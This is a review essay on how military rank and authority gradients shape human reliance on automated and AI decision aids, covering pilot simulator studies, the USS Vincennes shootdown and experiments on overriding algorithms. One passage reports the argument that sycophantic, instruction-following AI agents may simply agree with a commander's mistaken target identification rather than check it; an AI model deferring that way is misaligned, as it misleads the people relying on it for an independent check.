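Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. One question, whether officers could rely directly on an AI-generated overall picture of operations, came closer to measuring deference. Many said they could if tests had shown the system to be reliable and they understood how it worked. However, they were told to assume that other NATO members had approved a similar solution, so some may have been trusting their allies' judgement as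 well as the software. The officers had all served for about 10 to 15 years, so the survey again cannot be used to compare officers at different career stages.

Lushenko also cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, as evidence that senior British officers judge military AI by similar criteria. But that study is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise people's physical or mental performance beyond normal limits. It examines ethical principles such as dignity and informed consent. Officers' views on whether soldiers should accept enhancements are poor evidence of how they would respond to an AI's targeting recommendation.

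Researchers also can't compare ranks by combining surveys from different countries. Galliott and Wyatt surveyed Australian officer cadets and midshipmen in 2019 (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*), but any difference between these trainees and the Finnish officers could reflect nationality, the year or the questions rather than rank. Turunen and Keinonen give similar reasons for not comparing their results directly with American and Australian ones.

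### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two war colleges in October 2023, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four read about AI that worked at either the tactical or the strategic level, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline description that specified neither the level nor the type of oversight. All the officers rated their trust in and support for the technology from 1 to 5.

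Officers trusted and supported strategic AI under machine oversight the least, with trust 18.8% and support 18.3% below the baseline group. Of the four uses, they most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, the "minotaur warfare" that Lushenko later discussed with Sparrow. Their support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it.

These are differences between averages, so they do not show how many officers supported a system they distrusted. If every officer had rated support at 4 and trust at 3, average support would exceed average trust even though no officer expressed distrust. A better measure would be the share of officers who rated support high and trust low.

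An officer can have good reasons to support a system without trusting it. A colonel might want an aid that finds more missile launchers, even if it makes many mistakes, because she expects her captains to check its results. Pressure from above may be another reason. Lushenko said in the podcast that senior officers learn to support technologies they do not trust because military leaders describe AI as essential for keeping an advantage over the enemy. Finnish officers made a similar argument in 2025, when most favoured using AI as widely as possible and warned that restrictions would help an adversary. That may be a reason to adopt AI, but it does not make the AI's recommendations more accurate.

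A senior officer's approval is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than it may appear. Suppose that half of all colonels are confident in an aid. If 90% of the confident ones approve it for use, but only 20% of the doubtful ones do, the probability that a colonel who approves is confident is:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

If pressure to adopt AI leads 70% of the doubtful colonels to approve the aid too, the probability falls to 0.56. Approval is then almost no evidence of a colonel's confidence. A captain who treats approval as a guarantee may check the aid's results less carefully, even if the colonel approved it only because she expected careful checks.

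Supporting the adoption of an AI aid also differs from endorsing one of its recommendations. A colonel who approves the aid's classification of a truck may have examined the image herself, so her approval could be evidence that the classification is correct. Lushenko's officers rated general uses of AI, so his experiment cannot show how often senior officers endorse individual recommendations they doubt.

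### From stated trust to overrides

Trust ratings can suggest which systems officers would be willing to use and which changes might persuade them. They are less useful for predicting overrides, which also depend on self-confidence. Suppose that an officer has to classify a vehicle as military or civilian. She thinks that her own answer has a probability *c* of being right, and that the aid is right with probability *a*. If their errors are independent and the aid disagrees with her, the odds that she is right are:

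$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

When an officer disagrees with an AI aid, the odds favour her own answer only if she is more sure of it than she is of the aid's. A lieutenant and a colonel might both think that the aid is right 80% of the time. If the lieutenant is 70% sure of his answer and the colonel is 90% sure of hers, he should defer and she should override. So officers of different ranks might defer at different rates even if they trusted the aid equally. A lieutenant who is also 90% sure might still defer because he fears blame.

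Lushenko showed officers the same scenario before and after nine others, and their two ratings agreed 87% of the time. Their opinions were therefore fairly stable during the survey, but he did not compare them with decisions. The West Point study measured decisions. Its cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but it included no senior officers.

Mezzacappa and colleagues measured how much 26 soldiers trusted and relied on the equipment in the virtual exercise. Researchers could run a larger version with soldiers of several ranks, plant errors in the machine's advice, and measure how well each soldier performs without it. They could then check whether rank predicts who rejects the errors, and whether stated trust is a better predictor.

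## Rank inside a crew: airline simulators and the USS Vincennes

The war-college officers rated imaginary systems, and people do not always act as their ratings suggest. Professional pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough reason to do so. Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes, but in an experiment with students, a second person gave little protection against a faulty aid. When the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, senior officers relied on a junior sailor's mistaken report instead of the ship's radar data, which were correct.

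### The false fire warning

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports 1990s tests of pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported one, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine.

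The pilots all flew for a living, and almost all of them made the error. Professional experience therefore did not prevent it, and differences in experience among the pilots can have had little effect on it. Experience might matter more for less dramatic failures, where some pilots notice the problem and others do not.

A pilot could defend the shutdown as a precaution. If ignoring a real fire is 20 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a shutdown is the better choice whenever the chance of a real fire exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. But the pilots wrote afterwards that without other signs of fire it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

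Mosier and colleagues also tested whether holding some pilots accountable would make them more careful, and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The first result matters more for rank, because a promotion brings formal accountability but doesn't guarantee that the person will feel accountable.

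### What one person misses

Some of these errors might be ordinary lapses that would happen without any automation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press the right button when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced the events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

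Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Overall, they still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, averaging 88.7 compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their sense of responsibility was a better predictor of error. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). They answered these questions after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. But if people do watch less carefully when they share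 a job with a machine, they may do the same with a colleague.

### Two people watching one aid

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the same simulator and aid as before. The researchers randomly chose one student in each pair to be the pilot. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The copilot shared responsibility for monitoring and worked on multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

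On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better or worse than students working alone on either measure. The published version is Skitka (2000), *Automation bias and errors*.

Two people ought to miss much less than one if they watch independently. When each person misses a share *p* of events, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

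$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two people each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16% of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 35%, so the second person adds little.

The students' results rule out the possibility that the two members of a pair watched for events independently. If they had, an overall average of 1.85 missed events out of six would mean that students working alone missed about 43% of events and pairs about 19%, a gap of roughly 1.5 events. Given how much scores varied, a gap of about 0.7 would have been statistically significant. A small benefit from the second person could have gone undetected, but not one as large as independent checking would bring.

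Both members of a pair saw the same aid, so when it gave no alert, both may have felt reassured at the same time. Skitka also points to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. She cites an experiment on detecting brief flashes on a screen, in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The multiplication problems gave the copilots another reason to look away.

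Rank cannot explain the result, because the pairs were fellow students whose roles depended on chance. The copilots' silence might explain it, but the experiment recorded the pilot's button presses, so a copilot who noticed a problem and said nothing produced the same data as one who noticed nothing.

Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study of two-person crews of professional pilots also found errors of both kinds. But that study didn't test pilots alone, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped. Real copilots have far more training than the students did, can take the controls, and sit beside a captain who outranks them.

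### When the junior pilot notices

An authority gradient is a difference in status within a team that makes it harder for a junior member to object. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, trace the term to aviation research from 1992 and describe two ways a steep gradient leads to errors. The senior person may give incomplete instructions, wrongly assuming that the junior one knows the rest, or the junior person may have doubts and not voice them. They add that medical studies attribute a significant percentage of errors to how senior practitioners supervise.

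For a copilot to correct a captain who is following a faulty aid, he has to notice the fault, say so, and persuade the captain to act. Call the probabilities of these steps *n*, *s* and *a*, with each one conditional on the step before:

$$P(\text{correction}) = n \times s \times a$$

If a copilot notices 60% of faults and mentions half of those, and the captain acts on 70% of what he mentions, the crew will correct 21% of the faults. If training persuades the copilot to mention 90% of what he notices, the figure rises to 38%. But if the copilot has also come to rely on the aid and notices only 20% of faults, the same training raises the figure from 7% to 13%. An authority gradient makes the copilot less likely to speak up and the captain less likely to act on what he says, but much of the harm from automation bias comes earlier, when the copilot fails to notice the fault.

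Airlines adopted crew resource management after a series of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe it as training that helps teams make effective use of all their resources, including each pilot's opinion. It has since spread to cabin crew, ground staff and medicine. It is mostly an attempt to raise *s* and *a* in the formula. Its popularity is not evidence that copilots became better at challenging a captain who trusts a faulty aid. Accident rates can't show whether they did either, because aircraft, warning systems and training have all changed over the same decades.

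Cockpit automation may have made that training harder to apply. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), accident investigations and simulator research had shown that the automated systems of the time could harm communication and decision making within crews.

Skitka's experiment with pairs provides some evidence about a narrower kind of training. She gave one third of the participants the usual instructions, which said they could check the aid against the gauges and map. She told another third that they must check it. The rest also learned about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them.

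| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Participants who learned about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups, but they still followed more than 40% of them. They also missed about as many unannounced events as the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference. The training did not teach copilots how to challenge a pilot, so its effect on an authority gradient is unknown.

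### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares what the crew remembered with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system.

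| | What the recordings showed | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Climbing continuously, to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| **Identification signal** | The code that the airport had assigned to the flight | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| **Route** | Inside a commercial air corridor | Veering off its route toward an attack position |

The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". Higher command had shaped this starting assumption through standing guidance, under which US forces in the region treated every aircraft coming from Iran as a presumed enemy until they knew more. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, later ordered a correction to that guidance.

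About three minutes after the airliner took off, a sailor responsible for identifying aircraft picked up a military signal and announced that the plane was an F-14. The signal had not come from the airliner. The sailor had pointed his equipment at the airport, and its range setting did not automatically follow the aircraft as it flew away. He may have picked up a military plane on the ground, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried radio signals unusually far. The signal appeared only briefly, and the main Aegis radar never registered it.

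One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentions the suggestion in one clause of his review and does not say how the others responded. The officer may have let the matter drop because of his rank, because he was persuaded, or because there was no time.

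The captain, Will Rogers, had asked for and received permission to engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles if it ignored warnings. It did not answer repeated radio calls, but when it reached 20 miles he held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. The aircraft was then climbing through 10,000 feet.

Until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crew gave Captain Rogers its correct range and altitude. Then a petty officer who relayed information about air contacts began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing steadily. He repeated the report whenever the internal voice circuit was free, because he worried that the officers were too absorbed in the gunboats, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the petty officer first reported a descent.

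### Who relied on whom

The petty officer's report reached the captain through his principal adviser on air defence. Crist found that this adviser accepted the report without looking at the console directly in front of him, which showed the altitude increasing. The adviser testified about the sailors who reported to him, "I had no reason to doubt them." The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Cmdr. Lustig as the officer faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

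Rogers in turn relied on the adviser, whom he considered his best air-defence officer. He did not usually read the altitude display himself, because he thought the operators were better trained to do so. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, and he had set his own to follow the gunboats. He also ran the ship by "command by negation", a naval practice in which subordinates proceed unless the commander objects, so a commander in effect approves any error he does not know about.

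On the Vincennes, the most influential voice belonged to a petty officer, and officers far above him accepted what he said. An authority gradient would lead us to expect the reverse, with a quiet junior and an overbearing senior. The officers deferred to him for a sensible reason: he was supposed to be the one with the skill. Rank and expertise belonged to different people, so the person with the authority to fire depended on people who were trained to read the display but did not have to make the decision.

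Hierarchy still contributed to the mistake. Each time someone passed the report up a level, it was further removed from what the screen showed but more credible because of who was repeating it. Rogers testified that his confidence in his adviser confirmed to him that the aircraft was a threat, but by then the adviser's judgment added little to what the petty officer had told him.

Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, although the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If four people each have a 10% chance of misreading an altitude, all four will be wrong once in 10,000 times when they read it independently, but once in ten times when three of them repeat the first person's reading.

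A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case suggested that "scenario fulfilment" explained the petty officer's error. He had concluded that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and may then have rejected readings that did not fit. The ship had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the holiday weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody can test it on a single event.

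Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him to advise him directly. A less experienced officer, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, took over supervision of the air-tracking team. Crist concluded that this deprived the adviser of a second check on the information. An experienced officer in that post might have checked the altitude and contradicted the report before it went further up the chain of command.

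The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought that the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked within the next nine miles, and this one was heading toward the ship, had come from a military airfield and had not answered warnings. Crist believed that a glance at the console would have exposed the error, while Crowe argued that nobody can check every piece of data during a battle. Yet Crowe, too, recommended that an officer confirm any report that changes the assessment just as the captain is about to fire. Crist had reported an administrative censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

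The US military was judging its own personnel, so its conclusions about blame deserve some caution. Its finding about altitude is much more reliable, because the recordings agreed with data from another US ship, the Sides.

### Overriding a machine that made no recommendation

The gravest error aboard the Vincennes was the crew's belief that the aircraft was descending, which prevailed over correct computer data showing it climbing. The case is often used as a warning about trusting automation too much, but it also shows that a chain of command can pass along a mistake that contradicts a machine as well as one that agrees with it. The error would have been just as dangerous if every officer had been sceptical of computers.

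Strictly, however, this was not an override. Aegis did not recommend firing or holding fire, and Crowe stressed that it could not identify types of aircraft. Rogers did not choose the petty officer's report over Aegis's altitude reading, because he had only the report. The petty officer came closer to overriding Aegis, since the correct figures were on his console, but he may not have taken them in.

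The equipment was also partly at fault. The crew first suspected an F-14 because one of the ship's instruments picked up a military signal, and the sailor who announced it trusted what he saw. The crew therefore gave one brief machine reading too much weight relative to a long series of others. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* argues that interfaces can contribute to automation bias even among trained pilots. Interfaces can also contribute to people neglecting good data. Crowe recommended testing a display that would show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, where the captain could have seen it without relying on spoken reports.

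All this automation is old by current standards. The cockpit alerts announced faults in fixed phrases, and Aegis displayed measurements for people to interpret. An AI aid that classified the aircraft and gave its reasons could have shown Rogers a contradictory answer directly. But the crew could also have deferred to the aid, and a false classification might have spread through the control room as easily as the petty officer's report did.

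Research on how ranked crews handle such aids has barely begun. The nine teams in the trivia tournament worked with modern AI but had no chain of command like a ship's. Tomašev and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an authority gradient can also affect AI agents, because models that tend to flatter users and follow instructions may not challenge a request. They have not tested this with crews. If they are right and a commander announces that the contact is an F-14 before consulting an AI assistant, the assistant may agree with him instead of checking his identification.

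## Whether a superior's endorsement stops juniors from objecting

On the Vincennes, officers accepted a junior sailor's mistake. The more familiar worry about rank and AI is that a senior officer will approve a machine's wrong output and nobody below will challenge it. In the targeting cell, the colonel has approved the aid's classification of the truck as a missile launcher. The captain thinks it is a fuel tanker but says nothing. If the colonel's endorsement of an AI output is what silenced her, four things must be true:

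- She knew of the colonel's approval before she judged the image.
- She had grounds to think that the aid was wrong.
- She expected an objection to cost her more than silence.
- The aid's involvement made the colonel's view harder to challenge, not easier.

If the aid's involvement made no difference, this would be an ordinary problem of hierarchy, and the captain would also have kept quiet if the colonel had misread the image herself. There is some evidence that juniors can suffer for objecting. The evidence that a machine adds to a superior's authority is much weaker, and some of it suggests that a machine reduces that authority.

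### Who judges first

Juniors often judge before their superiors do. In Allegheny County, the call screener makes a recommendation before a supervisor decides whether to close a flagged case. In the Israeli official's account of targeting, analysts work on a target before a commander considers it. Juniors in these jobs usually have no superior's endorsement to defer to when they first see the aid's output.

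A junior may still guess what the superior will say. A screener who has watched her supervisor follow the score in 20 similar cases can expect the same in the next one. An order to rely on a system has a similar effect, because it approves the system's outputs in advance.

The order of work is also easy to change. If the software hid the colonel's approval until the captain had recorded her own answer, the approval could not affect that answer. She might still withdraw her answer after learning that the colonel disagreed, but the log would show the change.

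### When an endorsement is good evidence

A captain who gives way to a colonel may have learned something from the colonel's approval. When an officer and an aid disagree about whether a truck is a launcher or a tanker, the odds that the officer is right depend on her own probability of being right, *c*, and the aid's, *a*. The colonel's approval adds another factor. If the colonel approves a share *q* of the aid's right outputs and a share *r* of its wrong ones, and everyone's errors are independent, the odds that the captain is right become:

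$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{r}{q}$$

If the captain is 85% sure and disagrees with an aid that is right 80% of the time, she has a 59% chance of being right before she hears from the colonel. A careful colonel might approve 95% of the aid's right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. That colonel's approval would cut the captain's chance to 31%, so the captain should defer. A hurried colonel who approved the same share of right outputs but 80% of wrong ones would cut it only to 54%. The captain may not know which kind of colonel she has, and approval can mean little, as with the war-college officers who supported systems they did not fully trust.

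Juniors may also have poor grounds for objecting. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Clinicians | Accepted the AI's diagnosis after disagreeing | Gave a right answer after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
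| Otology professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Clinicians were right 96% of the time when they accepted the AI's diagnosis, and junior residents were wrong five times in six when they rejected it. A professor's advice to those residents to follow the AI would therefore usually have been good.

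People can also lose their doubts before a superior gets involved. Advice that conflicts with a person's tentative belief normally lowers their confidence, but AI advice raised it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians treated the patients and saw both groups respond equally well, but they struggled to learn from this that the AI was wrong.

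Inexperienced people may accept wrong advice whoever gives it. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with the advice. So when a junior doesn't object to advice a superior has endorsed, the endorsement may not be the reason.

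### The price of an objection

A junior who does have doubts must still decide whether to voice them. Let *p* be the probability, in the captain's judgement, that the aid's output is wrong. An objection costs her *k* in friction with the colonel whatever the truth turns out to be, and a further *m* if the aid was right. If she stays silent and the aid was wrong, she bears *d* in blame. Objecting is the cheaper choice for her when:

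$$k + (1-p)m < pd \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{k+m}{m+d}$$

Suppose that *k* is 1, *m* is 4 and *d* is 10. The captain should object if she thinks the aid has more than a 36% chance of being wrong, so she objects when she puts that chance at 59%. If the colonel has endorsed the output, objecting means contradicting a superior, which might raise *k* to 2. The colonel will also take most of the blame for a mistake, which might lower *d* to 3. The captain should then object only if she is at least 86% sure that the aid is wrong. If the colonel approves nearly everything, the chance that the aid is wrong is still 54% after his endorsement, but that is below the new threshold, so she keeps quiet. A careless endorsement is dangerous because it shifts blame away from the captain while giving her little information about whether the aid is right.

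These are only the consequences for the captain herself, so the harm of striking a fuel tanker affects her choice only to the extent that she expects to be blamed for it or cares about the harm itself.

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, thinks that military careers reward officers for following AI recommendations. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that others may judge a commander negligent or reckless for trusting his own expertise and being wrong, whereas a commander who followed an AI recommendation can say that he used the most advanced tool available. Hay presents this as a risk, and his article includes no data on what happened to officers who overrode a decision aid.

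### Bonuses for obedience

An experiment at two German business schools directly tested whether managers penalise people for overriding an algorithm. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam had decision-makers receive an algorithm's recommendation and then either follow it or use their own judgement. Managers, who could see all, one or none of the recommendations, then paid them a bonus, according to a press release on ResponseSource. The managers paid lower bonuses to people who had departed from the algorithm's advice, even when doing so had led to a better decision, as Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) also reported.

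The press release doesn't give the number of participants or the bonus amounts, so the penalty could have been large or trivial. It also states that employees came to rely too much on the algorithm because they feared punishment. Showing this requires comparing people whose managers could see the recommendations with people whose managers could not. The study's design may allow that comparison, but the press release does not report one.

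Whether juniors object depends partly on whether managers punish every override or only those that turn out badly. A blog post, *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, reports that penalties were especially likely after a bad outcome. In the formula, a penalty for mistaken overrides raises *m*, and a junior who is confident enough will still object. A penalty for all overrides raises *k*, and once *k* exceeds *d*, even a junior who is certain that the aid is wrong does better to stay silent.

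Overriding an aid can also improve a junior's reputation. If only skilled analysts overrode it, overriding it would be a sign of skill, so unskilled analysts would want to do it too. An organisation could therefore get too few objections from people who fear their managers and too many from people who want to impress them.

The manager need not have endorsed the recommendation beforehand in either case. So the bonus experiment supports the idea that overriding can be costly, but it does not measure how much an endorsement adds to the cost.

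### Regret after ignoring a superior

Social pressure can discourage people even when nobody punishes them. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market report and can get help from an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee sees that either the manager or colleagues usually use one of the two. Participants then read which one the employee chose and that the client complained about the report. They rated how much they would regret the choice, from 1 to 5.

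| What others usually used | What the employee used | Regret when the manager set the example | Regret when colleagues did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | AI tool | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| AI tool | AI tool | 4.01 | 3.82 |
| AI tool | Senior analyst | 3.42 | 3.10 |
| Senior analyst | Senior analyst | 3.28 | 3.13 |

People regretted using the AI more than using the analyst. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the difference was 1.14 points when others usually asked the analyst and 0.62 when others usually used the AI. This drop of 0.52 points was statistically significant, so others' example reduced the extra regret of using the AI. Going against others' usual choice, whichever it was, raised regret by 0.25 points.

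Regret was not reliably higher when the manager set the example than when a colleague did. The difference was 0.16 points (p = 0.106), and the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.36. But this average combines employees who followed the example with those who ignored it. If superiors put more pressure on juniors than colleagues do, the manager's example should have increased regret mainly among those who ignored it. In the table, the difference is similar in both groups, at about 0.15 points among employees who ignored the example and 0.17 among those who followed it.

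The employees most like a junior who overrides AI advice are those who saw the manager use AI but asked the analyst instead. They went against the manager's preference and reported less regret (3.42) than those who followed it and used the AI (4.01). Their alternative to the AI, however, was to consult another senior person.

The experiment tested only a weak form of endorsement. The manager used a tool but never approved a particular output or gave an opinion on what the employee should do. Kornowicz and colleagues left out such approval deliberately, and suggest that a superior with clearer status might have had more effect. Participants also never saw an AI output or decided whether to reject one. They reported how much regret they imagined feeling about a choice that was already fixed in the story.

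Some participants' comments fit the idea that juniors risk less by staying silent when a superior has endorsed the AI's output. Participants tended to blame people more than technology when things went wrong, which left the employee who had used AI with more of the blame. If a colonel has approved the output, a junior who follows it can blame the colonel as well as the AI.

Colleagues can also give an algorithm credibility. MIT Sloan describes employees who allocated stock with the help of algorithms. They overruled an algorithm they could understand but did not question an opaque one. They knew that their peers had helped develop and test the opaque algorithm, and the researchers found that this reduced their uncertainty. The opacity may also have deterred them from questioning it, since it is hard to argue with reasoning one cannot follow.

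### Whether a machine adds to a superior's authority

People seem more willing to disobey an AI supervisor than a human one. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI, including in an experiment where money was at stake. The first experiment suggested that this was because people perceived the AI as having less of a mind. Two later experiments varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, one using two AI supervisors and the other using two human ones.

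The results on AI supervisors don't show that juniors will readily object to an AI output that a colonel has approved, because those supervisors gave the orders themselves. In the targeting cell, the instruction comes from a person, who has a mind and can affect the captain's career. The captain also has to detect a factual error, whereas someone can refuse an unethical instruction without knowing anything the supervisor doesn't.

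To learn whether the aid adds to the colonel's authority, researchers would have to compare a colonel who relies on an aid with a colonel who gives the same judgement without one. An experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks comes close. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, had an AI produce advice on personal loan investments, then let bankers change it. Customers made a first decision, received advice and made a final decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

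- One group received the AI's own advice.
- Another received the advice as the bankers had left it, and learned that an AI and a banker had produced it together.
- The remaining group received the bankers' version too, but with a label that presented it as human advice.

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's own advice, especially for riskier investments, but only about as closely as advice that seemed to come from a banker alone. An online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made the advice more emotionally reassuring, but found no evidence that people thought it made the advice better.

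If soldiers reacted the same way, a colonel's approval would make the captain more likely to accept the aid's classification of the truck, but no more likely than if the colonel had classified it herself. The aid would still matter because it supplied the wrong answer, but it would not make the colonel harder to contradict.

The bank experiment is only a rough guide to the army. Only 137 customers took part, according to HEC Paris, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the joint and human labels. The bankers had also changed the kind of advice customers received, so the comparison with the AI's own advice does not isolate the effect of the banker's name. And a customer can ignore a banker's advice without risking punishment.

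Using AI may weaken a person's authority. Kornowicz and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients trusted physicians who used computer-aided diagnosis less than those who consulted colleagues or decided alone. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish authority from legitimacy, which depends on whether people regard an arrangement as appropriate. A captain may accept that the colonel is entitled to choose targets but think it improper for the colonel to adopt targets suggested by software.

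An aid could still make a colonel harder to challenge. The captain may count the aid and the colonel as two independent opinions when the colonel has only glanced at the aid's output. The colonel can also answer an objection by pointing to the aid's test results, which a captain with one blurred image cannot easily dispute. Both are plausible, but the bank's customers provide no evidence for either.

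### Helping juniors to object

Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, tested whether a robot could help juniors speak up. They formed ten groups, each with one experienced doctor and two students or less experienced doctors. Each group held three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine with a 28-centimetre robot on the table. In one discussion, the robot ignored the senior doctor, turned towards the juniors when they spoke, and asked the quieter junior "What do you think?" every minute. In another it treated everyone alike, and in the third it did not move.

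The title claims more than the results support. The senior doctors' speaking time varied significantly across the three discussions (p = 0.026). They tended to speak least when the robot ignored them, but their speaking time in that discussion did not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.053 and 0.089). The juniors did not speak significantly longer or more often. Speaking time is also a poor measure of dissent, because a junior may be speaking to agree.

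Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a language model that argued against the majority. They put 96 people into 24 online groups, each with three seniors and one junior, and assigned the roles at random. The seniors could award the junior extra pay. In tasks such as choosing whom to promote, the instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one.

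Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell that any of the objections came from the junior.

The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. The private channel led juniors to take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. So hiding who had raised an objection did not protect juniors as the researchers had expected. Each half had only about 12 juniors, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

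About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The juniors may have given way to rank, or they may have gone along with the majority, because they were outnumbered three to one. Testing groups of three juniors and one senior would help to separate the two explanations. The choices also had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the model helped groups avoid mistakes.

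A system of this kind would face a further difficulty in the targeting cell, where the opinion it has to challenge comes from another program and has a colonel's approval. The colonel would have to take one program's objection seriously enough to doubt the other's classification, and she might find a program easier to dismiss than a captain.

Automated aids can also reduce the discussion in which juniors might object. Hay cites NASA experiments comparing crews who used electronic checklists with automated cues and crews who used paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A robot that invites comments would first have to make up for this lost discussion.

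Changing the rewards may be more direct. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that depended partly on how confident the AI was, to encourage people to think for themselves where it would help most. The bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks. A commander with hundreds of targets to review might not accept that trade-off. Bonuses would also do little to influence a captain whose main fear is a bad report from her colonel.

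### The missing experiment

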